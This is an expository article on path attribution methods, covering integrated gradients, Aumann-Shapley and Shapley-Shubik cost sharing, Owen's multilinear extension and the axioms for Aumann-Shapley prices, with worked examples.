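# Aumann-Shapley cost sharing and the uniqueness theorems for path attribution methods

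## How a total is divided among inputs along a path

Aumann-Shapley cost sharing is a rule for dividing a joint cost among the demands that cause it. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the mathematics in their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, and economists used it to charge the users of a shared facility. In 2017 three researchers at Google applied the same formula to neural networks, as integrated gradients, to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. Both are path methods, which move the inputs from a starting point to their final values along a path and credit each input with the change that its own movement produces. There are infinitely many paths, and people usually justify choosing a particular one with a uniqueness theorem, a proof that only one rule satisfies a given list of conditions.

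### Shared costs and predictions

Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, describes a standard form of the economic problem. A group of agents jointly owns a production facility, and agent $i$ wants a quantity $x_i$ of a good that the facility makes for that agent alone. The cost function $F$ gives the cost $F(x)$ of meeting all the demands $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. There are no fixed costs, so $F(0) = 0$, and larger demands cost more. A cost sharing rule takes $F$ and $x$ and gives each agent a cost share, and the shares must add up to $F(x)$. A rule is needed only when the cost of an extra unit for one agent depends on what the others have ordered.

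Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, asked a similar question about neural networks. Here $F$ is one output of a trained network, such as the probability that a photograph shows a boat, and the question is how much of that output each input pixel accounts for. They argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. They therefore fix a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of every feature. They suggest a black picture for images and, for text, the zero vector in the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. In cost sharing the baseline is always zero demand.

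The quantity to divide is $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in $F$ from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The attribution $A_i(x, x', F)$ is the part of that change assigned to input $i$. A cost share is the special case with $x' = 0$.

Multiplying the change in each input by the partial derivative of $F$ at the final point gives attributions that sum to the total change when $F$ is linear, but this can fail when $F$ is nonlinear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its expenditure is the product of the amount bought, the price in foreign currency and the exchange rate. Over one quarter the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so expenditure rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Derivatives at the new values assign 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the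 exchange rate, for a total of 130.5. Derivatives at the old values assign 1, 44 and 2, for a total of 47. Neither total equals 86, so neither set of figures is much use for setting bonuses if the manufacturing department controls the amount and the procurement department negotiates the price.

The gradient can fail the same test on a neural network with a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0, and move $x$ from 0 to 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 until $x = 1$, then stays constant. Its derivative at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the change to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input.

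### Path methods

The remedy is to use derivatives along the whole path. Koster suggests thinking of the path as a production plan over time. The facility starts from nothing and produces each agent's good on some schedule until it has met every demand. At each moment, each agent pays the marginal cost of the units being made for that agent.

Formally, a path from $x'$ to $x$ is a continuous, piecewise smooth curve $\gamma(t) = (\gamma_1(t), \dots, \gamma_n(t))$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. Under the path method for $\gamma$, the attribution to input $i$ is

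$$A_i^{\gamma}(x, x', F) = \int_0^1 \gamma_i'(t)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\, dt .$$

The derivative is the rate at which $F$ responds to input $i$ at the current point, and $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the speed at which input $i$ is moving. An input that isn't moving receives no attribution at that moment, however sensitive $F$ is to it. The integral depends on the route but not on the speed of travel, because halving the speed over a stretch halves $\gamma_i'$ and doubles the time. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) required the path to be "smooth". Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, corrected this to "piecewise smooth", as in the definition above, because one of the 2017 paper's own example paths has a corner.

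A path is monotone if no coordinate reverses direction. In the production plan, this means the facility never takes back units it has delivered. When $F$ is non-decreasing in every input and the path rises monotonically from zero, both factors in the integral are nonnegative, so every cost share is too. A network's output can fall as well as rise between baseline and input, so its attributions can be negative as well as positive.

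The straight line is the path $\gamma(t) = x' + t\Delta$, where $\Delta = x - x'$ is the displacement from baseline to input. Every input covers the same fraction of its distance at the same time, $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the constant $\Delta_i$, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x', F) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x' + t\Delta)\, dt .$$

This is integrated gradients (IG). When $x' = 0$ and $F$ is a cost function, it is the Aumann-Shapley rule. Each input gets its displacement times the average derivative of $F$ with respect to that input along the line. For the importing firm, IG attributes about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86. On a real network, a computer approximates the integral by a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

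The definition allows the path to depend on $x$ and $x'$, but not on $F$. The Moulin-Shenker rule, which Koster studies, violates this condition by design. It slows down production of whatever has a high marginal cost, so its path changes with the cost function. In machine learning, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar method called Guided Integrated Gradients, which at each step moves the inputs with small gradients. Such rules also integrate derivatives along a curve, but they are not path methods in the sense used here. The discussion of linearity below shows what they lose as a result.

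Averaging widens the family. A mixture of path methods puts weights on several paths, again without looking at $F$, and averages their attributions. With finitely many paths $\gamma^1, \dots, \gamma^k$ and non-negative weights $c_j$ that sum to 1,

$$A_i(x, x', F) = \sum_{j} c_j\, A_i^{\gamma^j}(x, x', F),$$

and with infinitely many the sum becomes an integral against a probability measure $\mu^{x,x'}$ on the set of paths:

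$$A_i(x, x', F) = \int A_i^{\gamma}(x, x', F)\, d\mu^{x,x'}(\gamma).$$

The Shapley-Shubik rule is an equal mixture of all the paths that switch inputs from baseline to final value one at a time. Economists adopted mixtures because their proofs repeatedly led to them. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) represents additive cost sharing methods as mixtures of paths. For demands in whole units, *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) shows that the extreme methods, those that are not averages of others, charge costs step by step along a chain of demand vectors that does not depend on the cost function.

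### Four conditions that every path method meets

Completeness is the requirement that the attributions account for the whole change, neither more nor less:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i(x, x', F) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Economists call it budget balance. For smooth $F$ every path method has this property, and the proof takes a few lines. Let $g(t) = F(\gamma(t))$ be the value of $F$ at time $t$ along the path. By the chain rule,

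$$g'(t) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\, \gamma_i'(t).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$, on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals. If the path has corners, the same argument applies to each smooth stretch, and the values at the corners cancel when the results are added. The attributions from a mixture also sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, because a mixture averages lists of numbers that all have that sum.

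The argument depends only on the path's two endpoints, so it holds for a straight line, a staircase, or a path that detours and doubles back. Completeness therefore rules out the endpoint derivatives that gave 130.5 and 47, but it gives no reason to choose one path over another.

Linearity concerns sums of functions. For any two functions $F$ and $G$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$A_i(x, x', aF + bG) = a\,A_i(x, x', F) + b\,A_i(x, x', G).$$

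Economists mostly work with the case $a = b = 1$ and call it additivity. Sun and Sundararajan justify it on procedural grounds. If a system consists of independent processes whose results add, one can do the accounts for each process separately and get the same answer as for the whole. Path methods satisfy linearity because differentiation and integration are both linear, provided that $F$, $G$ and their combination all use the same path. The Moulin-Shenker rule does not meet this condition, because its curve for $F + G$ generally differs from both the curve for $F$ and the curve for $G$. Koster identifies the resulting loss of additivity as the rule's drawback.

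Dummy is the condition that $A_i(x, x', F) = 0$ whenever $F$ does not vary with $x_i$ anywhere. Path methods satisfy it because the integrand for $x_i$ is then zero along the whole path. In cost sharing, it keeps an agent whose good is free to produce from subsidising the others. Sundararajan and colleagues call this condition Sensitivity(b).

Implementation invariance has no separate name in economics, where a rule only ever receives the cost function itself. Networks make it a live issue because two of them can have different weights, or even different architectures, and still return the same output for every input. The condition is that such networks get the same attributions:

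$$F(z) = G(z) \text{ for all } z \quad \Longrightarrow \quad A_i(x, x', F) = A_i(x, x', G).$$

Path methods use only the partial derivatives of the function, so their attributions do not depend on how a network implements it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score backwards through the network layer by layer, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that both methods replace derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general, so the result can depend on the layers in between.

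### One function, three routes

Take $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,2)$. The total to divide is $F(1,2) - F(0,0) = 2$. The partial derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1} = 2x_1x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} = x_1^2 .$$

Along the straight line the point at time $t$ is $(t, 2t)$, with speeds 1 and 2. The attributions are

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 2 \cdot t \cdot 2t \cdot 1\, dt = \frac{4}{3}, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 2\, dt = \frac{2}{3}.$$

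Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that for a product of powers of the inputs, each measured from the baseline, the straight-line path divides the total in proportion to the exponents. The exponents here are 2 and 1, so the ratio is two to one.

Suppose instead that $x_1$ rises first, from 0 to 1, while $x_2$ stays at 0. Along this stretch $\partial F / \partial x_1 = 2x_1x_2$ is zero, so $x_1$ receives nothing. Then $x_2$ rises from 0 to 2 with $x_1$ fixed at 1. Here $\partial F / \partial x_2 = 1$, so $x_2$ receives the full 2, and the split is $(0, 2)$.

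If $x_2$ increases first, its derivative $x_1^2$ is zero throughout, so its share is 0. Then $x_1$ increases from 0 to 1 with $x_2$ fixed at 2, and its share is $\int_0^1 4s\, ds = 2$. The split is $(2, 0)$.

Everything in between is available too. The curved path $(t, 2t^k)$, for any $k > 0$, gives

$$A_1 = \frac{4}{k+2}, \qquad A_2 = \frac{2k}{k+2},$$

and as $k$ runs from near zero to very large values the split passes through every division of the total between $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. All of these paths are monotone, and all of the resulting rules meet the four conditions above. The importing firm has the same problem with money attached. If the amount changes first, then the price, then the exchange rate, the manufacturing department answers for 1 of the 86. In the reverse order it answers for 18.

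### What a uniqueness theorem would settle

The disagreement comes entirely from interaction between the inputs. Sun and Sundararajan prove that it vanishes when there is none, that is, when $F(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. Additivity lets one attribute each $f_j$ separately. By dummy, input $i$ gets zero from every $f_j$ except its own. By completeness it must get the whole of what remains, so

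$$A_i(x, x', F) = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i').$$

Only one division is possible, and every path gives it. This is a small uniqueness theorem. The larger ones have the same form, stating that any rule that satisfies certain axioms on every function in a given class must be one particular rule. For functions like $x_1^2x_2$, the three conditions used in this proof are too weak to determine a single division, as the three routes show, so any theorem that singles out one path needs a further axiom.

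*Spectral Integrated Gradients* reports that the choice of path significantly affects the quality of attributions. It lists alternatives to the straight line that run through progressively sharper versions of a blurred image, through adversarial examples or through the latent space of a generative model. According to *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), the choice matters because the path determines which regions of the model's behaviour enter the explanation. The straight line is still the most widely used path, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

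A uniqueness theorem depends on its class of functions as much as on its axioms. A theorem about all cost functions excludes a rival rule if the rule violates an axiom on some cost function, which may not be the one at hand. Sun and Sundararajan cite a result that when marginal costs are increasing, the Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies the same axioms that single out the Shapley-Shubik rule on the full class. Enlarging the class can also invalidate a proof that relies on a property the new functions lack. Friedman's theorem concerns costs that never fall as demands grow. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to networks, whose outputs can rise or fall as inputs grow, and Lundstrom and colleagues later showed that the resulting claim was false.

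## The Shapley value as an integral along the diagonal

Lloyd Shapley proved a uniqueness theorem of this form in 1953. It concerned dividing a joint profit among people who each either join a group or stay out, so it involved no quantities and no paths. Guillermo Owen and, separately, Aumann and Shapley introduced the straight line when they rewrote Shapley's rule as an integral. Owen replaced the choice between joining and staying out with a probability of joining, while Aumann and Shapley replaced a few players with a continuum of tiny ones. The two constructions can give different attributions for the same function $F$.

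### Cooperative games

A cooperative game has a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and a function $v$ that gives the worth $v(S)$ of every coalition $S \subseteq N$. The worth is the total that the members of $S$ can obtain by themselves, and $v(\emptyset) = 0$. In the glove game, player 1 owns a left glove and players 2 and 3 each own a right glove. A pair sells for 1 and a single glove for nothing, so $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ contains player 1 and at least one of the others, and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise.

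To find the Shapley value, let the players arrive one at a time and pay each of them the amount by which the worth rises on their arrival. Then average over all $n!$ orders $R$:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right],$$

where $P_i^R$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $R$. In the glove game player 1 adds 1 in four of the six orders, all except the two in which player 1 comes first, and so gets $2/3$. Player 2 adds 1 only in the order 1, 2, 3, and player 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2, so they get $1/6$ each.

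Many orders give $i$ the same predecessors. If $S$ has $s$ members, exactly $s!(n-s-1)!$ orders put the members of $S$ before $i$ and everyone else after, so

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

*The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, presents a version of Shapley's theorem for students. It states that the Shapley value is the only rule that divides all of $v(N)$ and satisfies the symmetry, dummy and additivity axioms. Symmetry requires equal payments to two players who would add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Dummy and additivity are as before, with players in place of inputs and games in place of functions.

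The uniqueness proof breaks a game into unanimity games. For a coalition $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ has worth 1 for every coalition that contains all of $T$ and worth 0 for the rest. Every game $v$ can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples $c_T u_T$. In the game $c_T u_T$, players outside $T$ get zero by the dummy axiom, and members of $T$ get equal amounts by symmetry. Those amounts add up to $c_T$, so each member gets $c_T / |T|$. Additivity then determines the payments in $v$. The glove game is $u_{\{1,2\}} + u_{\{1,3\}} - u_{\{1,2,3\}}$, so player 1 gets $\frac12 + \frac12 - \frac13 = \frac23$ and player 2 gets $\frac12 - \frac13 = \frac16$, as before.

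### Owen's extension from coalitions to probabilities

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, turned $v$ into a function of continuous variables. Suppose that player $i$ joins with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The expected worth of the coalition that forms is

$$f(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} p_i \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j).$$

This is the multilinear extension of $v$. Its domain is the cube $[0,1]^n$, and each corner of the cube is a coalition. If $p_i$ is 1 for the members of $S$ and 0 for everyone else, then $S$ forms with certainty and $f(p) = v(S)$. "Multilinear" means that $f$ is linear in each $p_i$ while the other variables stay fixed. A multilinear function of $n$ variables has $2^n$ coefficients, and its values at the $2^n$ corners determine them, so only one multilinear function agrees with $v$ at every corner. For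 the glove game it is

$$f = p_1(p_2 + p_3 - p_2p_3),$$

the probability that player 1 joins and at least one of the others does too.

Because $f$ is linear in $p_i$, its derivative in $p_i$ is the difference between its values at $p_i = 1$ and $p_i = 0$. That difference is the expected amount that $i$ adds to a random coalition of the others. When everyone joins with the same probability $t$, a particular coalition $S$ of $s$ other players forms with probability $t^s(1-t)^{n-s-1}$, so

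$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} t^s (1-t)^{n-s-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

Integrating over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, provided that

$$\int_0^1 t^s (1-t)^{n-s-1}\, dt = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

Sun and Sundararajan prove this identity by integration by parts. Each step lowers the power of $t$ by one and raises the power of $1-t$ by one:

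$$\int_0^1 t^s(1-t)^m\, dt = \frac{s}{m+1} \int_0^1 t^{s-1}(1-t)^{m+1}\, dt .$$

After $s$ steps, only $(1-t)^{s+m}$ remains to be integrated, and its integral is $1/(s+m+1)$. Setting $m = n-s-1$ and collecting the factors gives the right-hand side.

The identity can also be proved without evaluating the integral. Suppose each player's arrival time is drawn independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$. If $i$ arrives at time $t$, the chance that exactly the members of $S$ have already arrived is $t^s(1-t)^{n-s-1}$. Integrating over $t$ gives the overall chance that $S$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$. All $n!$ arrival orders are equally likely, and $s!(n-s-1)!$ of them put exactly the members of $S$ before $i$, so this chance is also $s!(n-s-1)!/n!$.

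The result is the diagonal formula:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt .$$

The points $(t, \dots, t)$ form the diagonal of the cube, from the corner where nobody joins to the corner where everybody does. Every $p_i$ moves along it at speed 1, so the right-hand side is the straight-line path method applied to $f$, with baseline $(0, \dots, 0)$ and input $(1, \dots, 1)$. For the glove game,

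$$\varphi_1 = \int_0^1 (2t - t^2)\, dt = \frac23, \qquad \varphi_2 = \varphi_3 = \int_0^1 t(1-t)\, dt = \frac16 .$$

The Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value for measuring voting power, uses only the derivatives of $f$ at the centre of the cube, where every $p_i$ is $\frac12$. In the glove game these are $\frac34$, $\frac14$ and $\frac14$, which add up to $\frac54$, more than the 1 available to divide. The importing firm's endpoint derivatives also gave the wrong total.

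Owen recommended the extension for computing the values of large games. In a large voting body, for example, the derivative at $(t, \dots, t)$ is the probability that member $i$'s vote decides the outcome when each of the others votes yes with probability $t$. One can estimate that probability with a normal approximation, without listing all the coalitions.

### Games with a continuum of players

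Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, studied games that serve as models of mass phenomena in economics, where no individual player has any special significance. The players are the points of an interval, and the coalitions are its measurable subsets. A measure $\mu$ gives the size of each coalition, for example the fraction of a country's land that its members own. The measure is non-atomic if every coalition of positive size splits into two coalitions of positive size, which means that a single player always has size zero. Many non-atomic games have the form

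$$v(S) = F(\mu_1(S), \dots, \mu_m(S)), \qquad F(0, \dots, 0) = 0,$$

where $\mu_k(S)$ is the fraction of resource $k$ that coalition $S$ holds, and $F$ gives the worth of a bundle of resources.

With infinitely many players, there is no list of $n!$ equally likely orders to average over, so Aumann and Shapley defined a value by axioms instead. A value divides the total worth among the players, and it must be linear, symmetric, positive and efficient. Efficiency is the same property as completeness. Positivity means that if adding members never reduces a coalition's worth, no coalition gets a negative amount. In the survey *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, Neyman (2001) explains that no value exists on the space of all games with a continuum of players. Exactly one value exists on a smaller space, which contains every game of the form above with a continuously differentiable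 $F$.

The uniqueness argument starts from powers of a single measure. Take $v(S) = \mu(S)^k$, where the whole population has size 1. Any reshuffling of the players that preserves $\mu$ leaves this game unchanged, and by symmetry it must leave the value unchanged too. Neyman notes that the only divisions with this property are multiples of $\mu$ itself, and efficiency makes the multiple 1. Linearity then takes care of products, because

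$$\mu_1\mu_2 = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_1 + \mu_2)^2 - \mu_1^2 - \mu_2^2\right].$$

The whole population has size 2 under $\mu_1 + \mu_2$, so the squared term is worth 4 in total and coalition $S$ gets $2(\mu_1(S) + \mu_2(S))$ of it. Subtracting its shares of the other two terms and halving leaves $\frac12(\mu_1(S) + \mu_2(S))$. The holders of each resource therefore split half of the worth in proportion to what they hold. Sums of such powers come arbitrarily close to every game in the space, so a continuity argument extends the result to all of them.

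For continuously differentiable $F$ the value has an explicit formula:

$$\varphi_v(S) = \int_0^1 \sum_{k=1}^m \mu_k(S)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_k}(t, \dots, t)\, dt .$$

With $F = y_1y_2$, both partial derivatives equal $t$ on the diagonal and integrate to $\frac12$, which agrees with the calculation for $\mu_1\mu_2$.

Large finite games show where this diagonal comes from. Suppose that player $i$ holds a fraction $w_{ik}$ of resource $k$, and again draw the arrival times uniformly. Each player is present at time $t$ with probability $t$, so the players present hold, on average, a fraction $t$ of every resource. The variance of their share of resource $k$ is $t(1-t)\sum_i w_{ik}^2$, which is at most a quarter of the largest single holding. At $t = \frac12$, the standard deviation is 0.05 with 100 equal players and 0.005 with 10,000. The combined holdings of the players present at time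 $t$ are therefore close to $(t, \dots, t)$. If player $i$ arrives at that moment, they add about $\sum_k w_{ik}\, \partial F/\partial y_k(t, \dots, t)$, and averaging over arrival times gives the integral.

Neyman states the corresponding limit theorem. For every continuously differentiable $F$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, if each player's holdings are smaller than $\delta$, the Shapley value of every coalition is within $\varepsilon$ of the integral. Owen's formula, by contrast, is exact for any finite number of players, because the coordinates along its diagonal are probabilities. In the continuum formula they are quantities, and the actual holdings of a small group of players can be far from the diagonal.

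Neyman reports that two games have the same value if they agree on all coalitions that are nearly proportional samples. For example, what a coalition with all the land and no labour could produce doesn't affect what anyone gets.

To get a cost sharing rule, treat each infinitesimal unit of demand as a player. Let $\mu_i(S)$ be the fraction of the units of good $i$ that belong to $S$, and let $v(S) = F(x_1\mu_1(S), \dots, x_n\mu_n(S))$ be the cost of producing the units in $S$. For the coalition of all units of good $i$, $\mu_i$ is 1 and the other measures are 0. The formula then gives this coalition

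$$x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(tx)\, dt,$$

which is the Aumann-Shapley rule. Every unit of good $i$ carries the same charge, the integral without the factor $x_i$, and economists call it the Aumann-Shapley price.

### Two diagonals for one function

We can also treat each whole input as a single player that either stays at its baseline value or moves all the way to its final value. For a coalition $S$, let $v(S)$ be the value of $F$ when the inputs in $S$ have moved and the others have not, minus $F(x')$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this, without the subtracted constant, as the "single-reference value", one of several ways to define a cooperative game from a model. The game depends only on the values of $F$ at the $2^n$ corners of the box between $x'$ and $x$. Its Shapley value gives each input the average effect of switching it, taken over all orders of the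 inputs, so it is the Shapley-Shubik rule.

By Owen's formula, the Shapley-Shubik rule is a diagonal integral too, but of a different function. Write $G(p) = F(x_1' + p_1\Delta_1, \dots, x_n' + p_n\Delta_n)$ for $F$ itself on the cube, and $\hat F(p)$ for the multilinear function with the same corner values as $G$. Then

$$\text{Aumann-Shapley: } \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt, \qquad \text{Shapley-Shubik: } \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat F}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt .$$

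At the centre of the cube, $G$ is the value of $F$ when every input has moved half of its distance. $\hat F$ there is the average of $F$ over all the corners, as if a separate coin toss decided whether each input moves the whole distance or not at all. When $F$ is curved, its value at the average of the corners generally differs from the average of its values at the corners.

The function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,2)$ illustrates the difference. On the cube, $G = 2p_1^2p_2$. This is 2 at the corner $(1,1)$ and 0 at the other three, so the interpolant is $\hat F = 2p_1p_2$. It has $p_1$ in place of $p_1^2$ because the two are equal at 0 and at 1. Both partial derivatives of $\hat F$ are $2t$ on the diagonal, so the Shapley-Shubik attributions are $(1, 1)$, the average of the splits $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$ that come from moving one input after the other. The Aumann-Shapley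 attributions are $(\frac43, \frac23)$. Replacing $x_1^2$ with $x_1^{10}$ would change them to $(\frac{20}{11}, \frac{2}{11})$ and leave the Shapley-Shubik attributions at $(1, 1)$.

Dividing the inputs into smaller players takes one rule into the other. Sun and Sundararajan observe that if one cuts the box into a fine grid and averages over random monotone walks along its edges, the walks concentrate around the diagonal, and for sufficiently regular functions the average tends to the Aumann-Shapley rule. In the example, cut each input's movement into $m$ equal steps and take all orders of the $2m$ steps as equally likely. The average attribution to $x_1$ is then

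$$A_1 = \frac43 - \frac{1}{3m}.$$

With one step per input, this is the Shapley-Shubik figure of 1. The figure is $\frac76$ with two steps and 1.3 with ten, and it approaches $\frac43$ as $m$ grows.

### When the two rules coincide

Sun and Sundararajan proved that the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules agree whenever $F$ is the sum of a multilinear function and a separable function, meaning one in which the inputs do not interact. This follows from the diagonal formula. If $F$ is multilinear, then so is $G$. A multilinear function is determined by its corner values, so $\hat F = G$ and the two integrals are the same. All path methods agree on separable functions. Both rules are additive, so they also agree on sums of the two kinds of function.

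The importing firm's expenditure is a product of three variables and therefore multilinear. The variables can change in six orders, in which the amount bought accounts for 1, 1, 1.5, 12, 18 and 18 of the increase. The average is 8.6 after rounding, the same as the integrated gradients figure. Averaging over orders can require $2^n$ function evaluations. For a product of $n$ variables, however, Sun and Sundararajan give an algorithm that groups the coalitions by size and takes only about $n^2$ steps for each attribution.

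Path methods can still disagree on multilinear functions. For $F = x_1x_2$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the curve $(t, t^k)$ attributes $1/(k+1)$ to $x_1$ and the rest to $x_2$. Putting weight $1/(k+1)$ on the order in which $x_2$ moves first and the remaining weight on the other order gives the same split. Sun and Sundararajan show that, on multilinear functions, every path method gives the same attributions as some weighted average of the switching orders. Affine scale invariance makes the weights the same for all baselines and inputs. Anonymity, the requirement that relabelling the inputs only relabels the attributions, makes the weights equal across orders, which leaves only one rule.

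They also proved a converse. If the two rules agree on $F$ for every baseline and every input, then $F$ must be the sum of a multilinear and a separable function. An equivalent test is that

$$\frac{\partial^3 F}{\partial x_i^2\, \partial x_j} = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \neq j .$$

The function $x_1^2x_2$ fails because its third derivative, taken twice in $x_1$ and once in $x_2$, is 2. A simple neural network, the logistic function applied to $x_1 + x_2$, also fails.

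The proof for two inputs uses a rectangle with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. The straight line between them cuts the rectangle into two triangles, and the two switching orders follow the rectangle's edges. By Green's theorem, the attributions to $x_2$ along two routes differ by the integral of $\partial^2F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ over the area between the routes. For $x_1^2x_2$ this mixed derivative is $2x_1$, and its integrals over the triangles are $\frac23$ and $\frac43$, so $x_2$ gets 0 if it moves first, $\frac23$ along the straight line and 2 if it moves last. The Shapley-Shubik attribution is the average of those for the two edge routes, so it matches the straight-line attribution only when the two triangles have equal integrals. Sun and Sundararajan compare overlapping rectangles to show that if the two integrals are equal in every rectangle, the mixed derivative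 must be constant. With more than two inputs, they apply the same argument to each pair while holding the others fixed.

The words "every baseline" are essential, and Sun and Sundararajan note that their proof depends on them. The function $F = x_1^2x_2^2$ fails the derivative test, but both rules still split the total equally for every input when the baseline is zero. From the baseline $(1,0)$ to the input $(2,1)$, the total is 4, and $x_1$ gets $\frac76$ under the Aumann-Shapley rule and $\frac32$ under the Shapley-Shubik rule. In cost sharing, where the baseline is always zero, the two rules can therefore agree on cost functions outside Sun and Sundararajan's class.

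## Axioms for Aumann-Shapley prices

Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, used the Aumann-Shapley rule to set telephone charges within an organisation. The organisation buys service in bulk and has to recover the full cost from a large number of small users at fair rates. The paper treats this as a game with a continuum of players and charges each unit of service its value in the game. Cornell University, where all three worked, adopted the scheme for its internal telephone bills. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) later proposed the same prices for freight, to reflect what a unit of cargo for each destination contributes to the total cost of transport.

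In 1982, two papers independently justified Aumann-Shapley prices without game theory, which is an awkward basis for explaining a telephone bill to a department that complains about it. *Allocation of Shared Costs* (Billera and Heath, 1982) showed that exactly one procedure for estimating unit costs has four desirable properties. *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices* (Mirman and Tauman, 1982) derived the same prices from axioms about cost functions and quantities alone. Later papers usually state the result with five axioms.

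### The five axioms

A price mechanism takes a cost function $F$ and a vector of demands $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ and gives a unit price $p_i(F, x)$ for each good $i$. The cost share of good $i$ is $x_i\,p_i(F,x)$. The mechanism must work for any number of goods $m$, because one of the axioms compares problems with different numbers of goods. The cost functions are continuously differentiable, again with $F(0) = 0$.

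Cost sharing is completeness written in prices: revenue must equal cost, so $\sum_i x_i\, p_i(F,x) = F(x)$.

Additivity is the same axiom as before, applied to prices instead of attributions, so a firm can calculate prices from its labour and raw material costs separately and add the results. Mirman, Samet and Tauman (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices*, value the axiom mainly because it reduces a complicated cost function to simple parts. Their reason is one of convenience, and several of the later theorems do not assume additivity.

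Rescaling says that units of measurement don't matter. If a firm switches from kilograms to tonnes, the price per tonne must be 1,000 times the price per kilogram. Formally, if $G(y) = F(\lambda_1y_1, \dots, \lambda_my_m)$ with every $\lambda_i$ positive, then

$$p_i(G, y) = \lambda_i\, p_i\big(F, (\lambda_1y_1, \dots, \lambda_my_m)\big).$$

Consistency says that goods that are the same for cost purposes have the same price. The standard example is a manufacturer of red and blue cars. The colour has no effect on the cost, so the cost of $x_1$ red cars and $x_2$ blue ones is $F(x_1,x_2) = G(x_1+x_2)$, where $G$ is the cost function for cars. The axiom requires

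$$p_1(F, x) = p_2(F, x) = p(G, x_1 + x_2).$$

In *Cost sharing*, Haimanko (2001) states the axiom for groups of goods. If cars and trucks are made in the same plant and the cost depends on the total number of cars, whatever their color, then red and blue cars must each have the price that the mechanism would give to cars as a single good. This holds even if buyers prefer red cars, because the mechanism uses only costs to set prices.

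Mirman and colleagues point out that without consistency, relabelling products can change their prices. Suppose a firm divides a joint charge of 900 equally among its product lines, so that cars and trucks are charged 450 each. If the accountant lists red and blue cars as separate lines, each of the three lines is charged 300, and the total for cars rises to 600 even though production has not changed.

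Positivity requires that no price be negative if $F$ is non-decreasing in every good at all output levels up to $x$. Given additivity, this is equivalent to requiring that prices under $F$ be at least as high as under $G$ whenever $F - G$ is non-decreasing over that range.

None of the five axioms involves what consumers are willing to pay. Mirman and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because prices that responded to demand would make some goods subsidise others. Even so, Mirman and Tauman proved that, for a general class of cost functions, there is an equilibrium in which consumers facing Aumann-Shapley prices buy exactly the quantities used to compute those prices.

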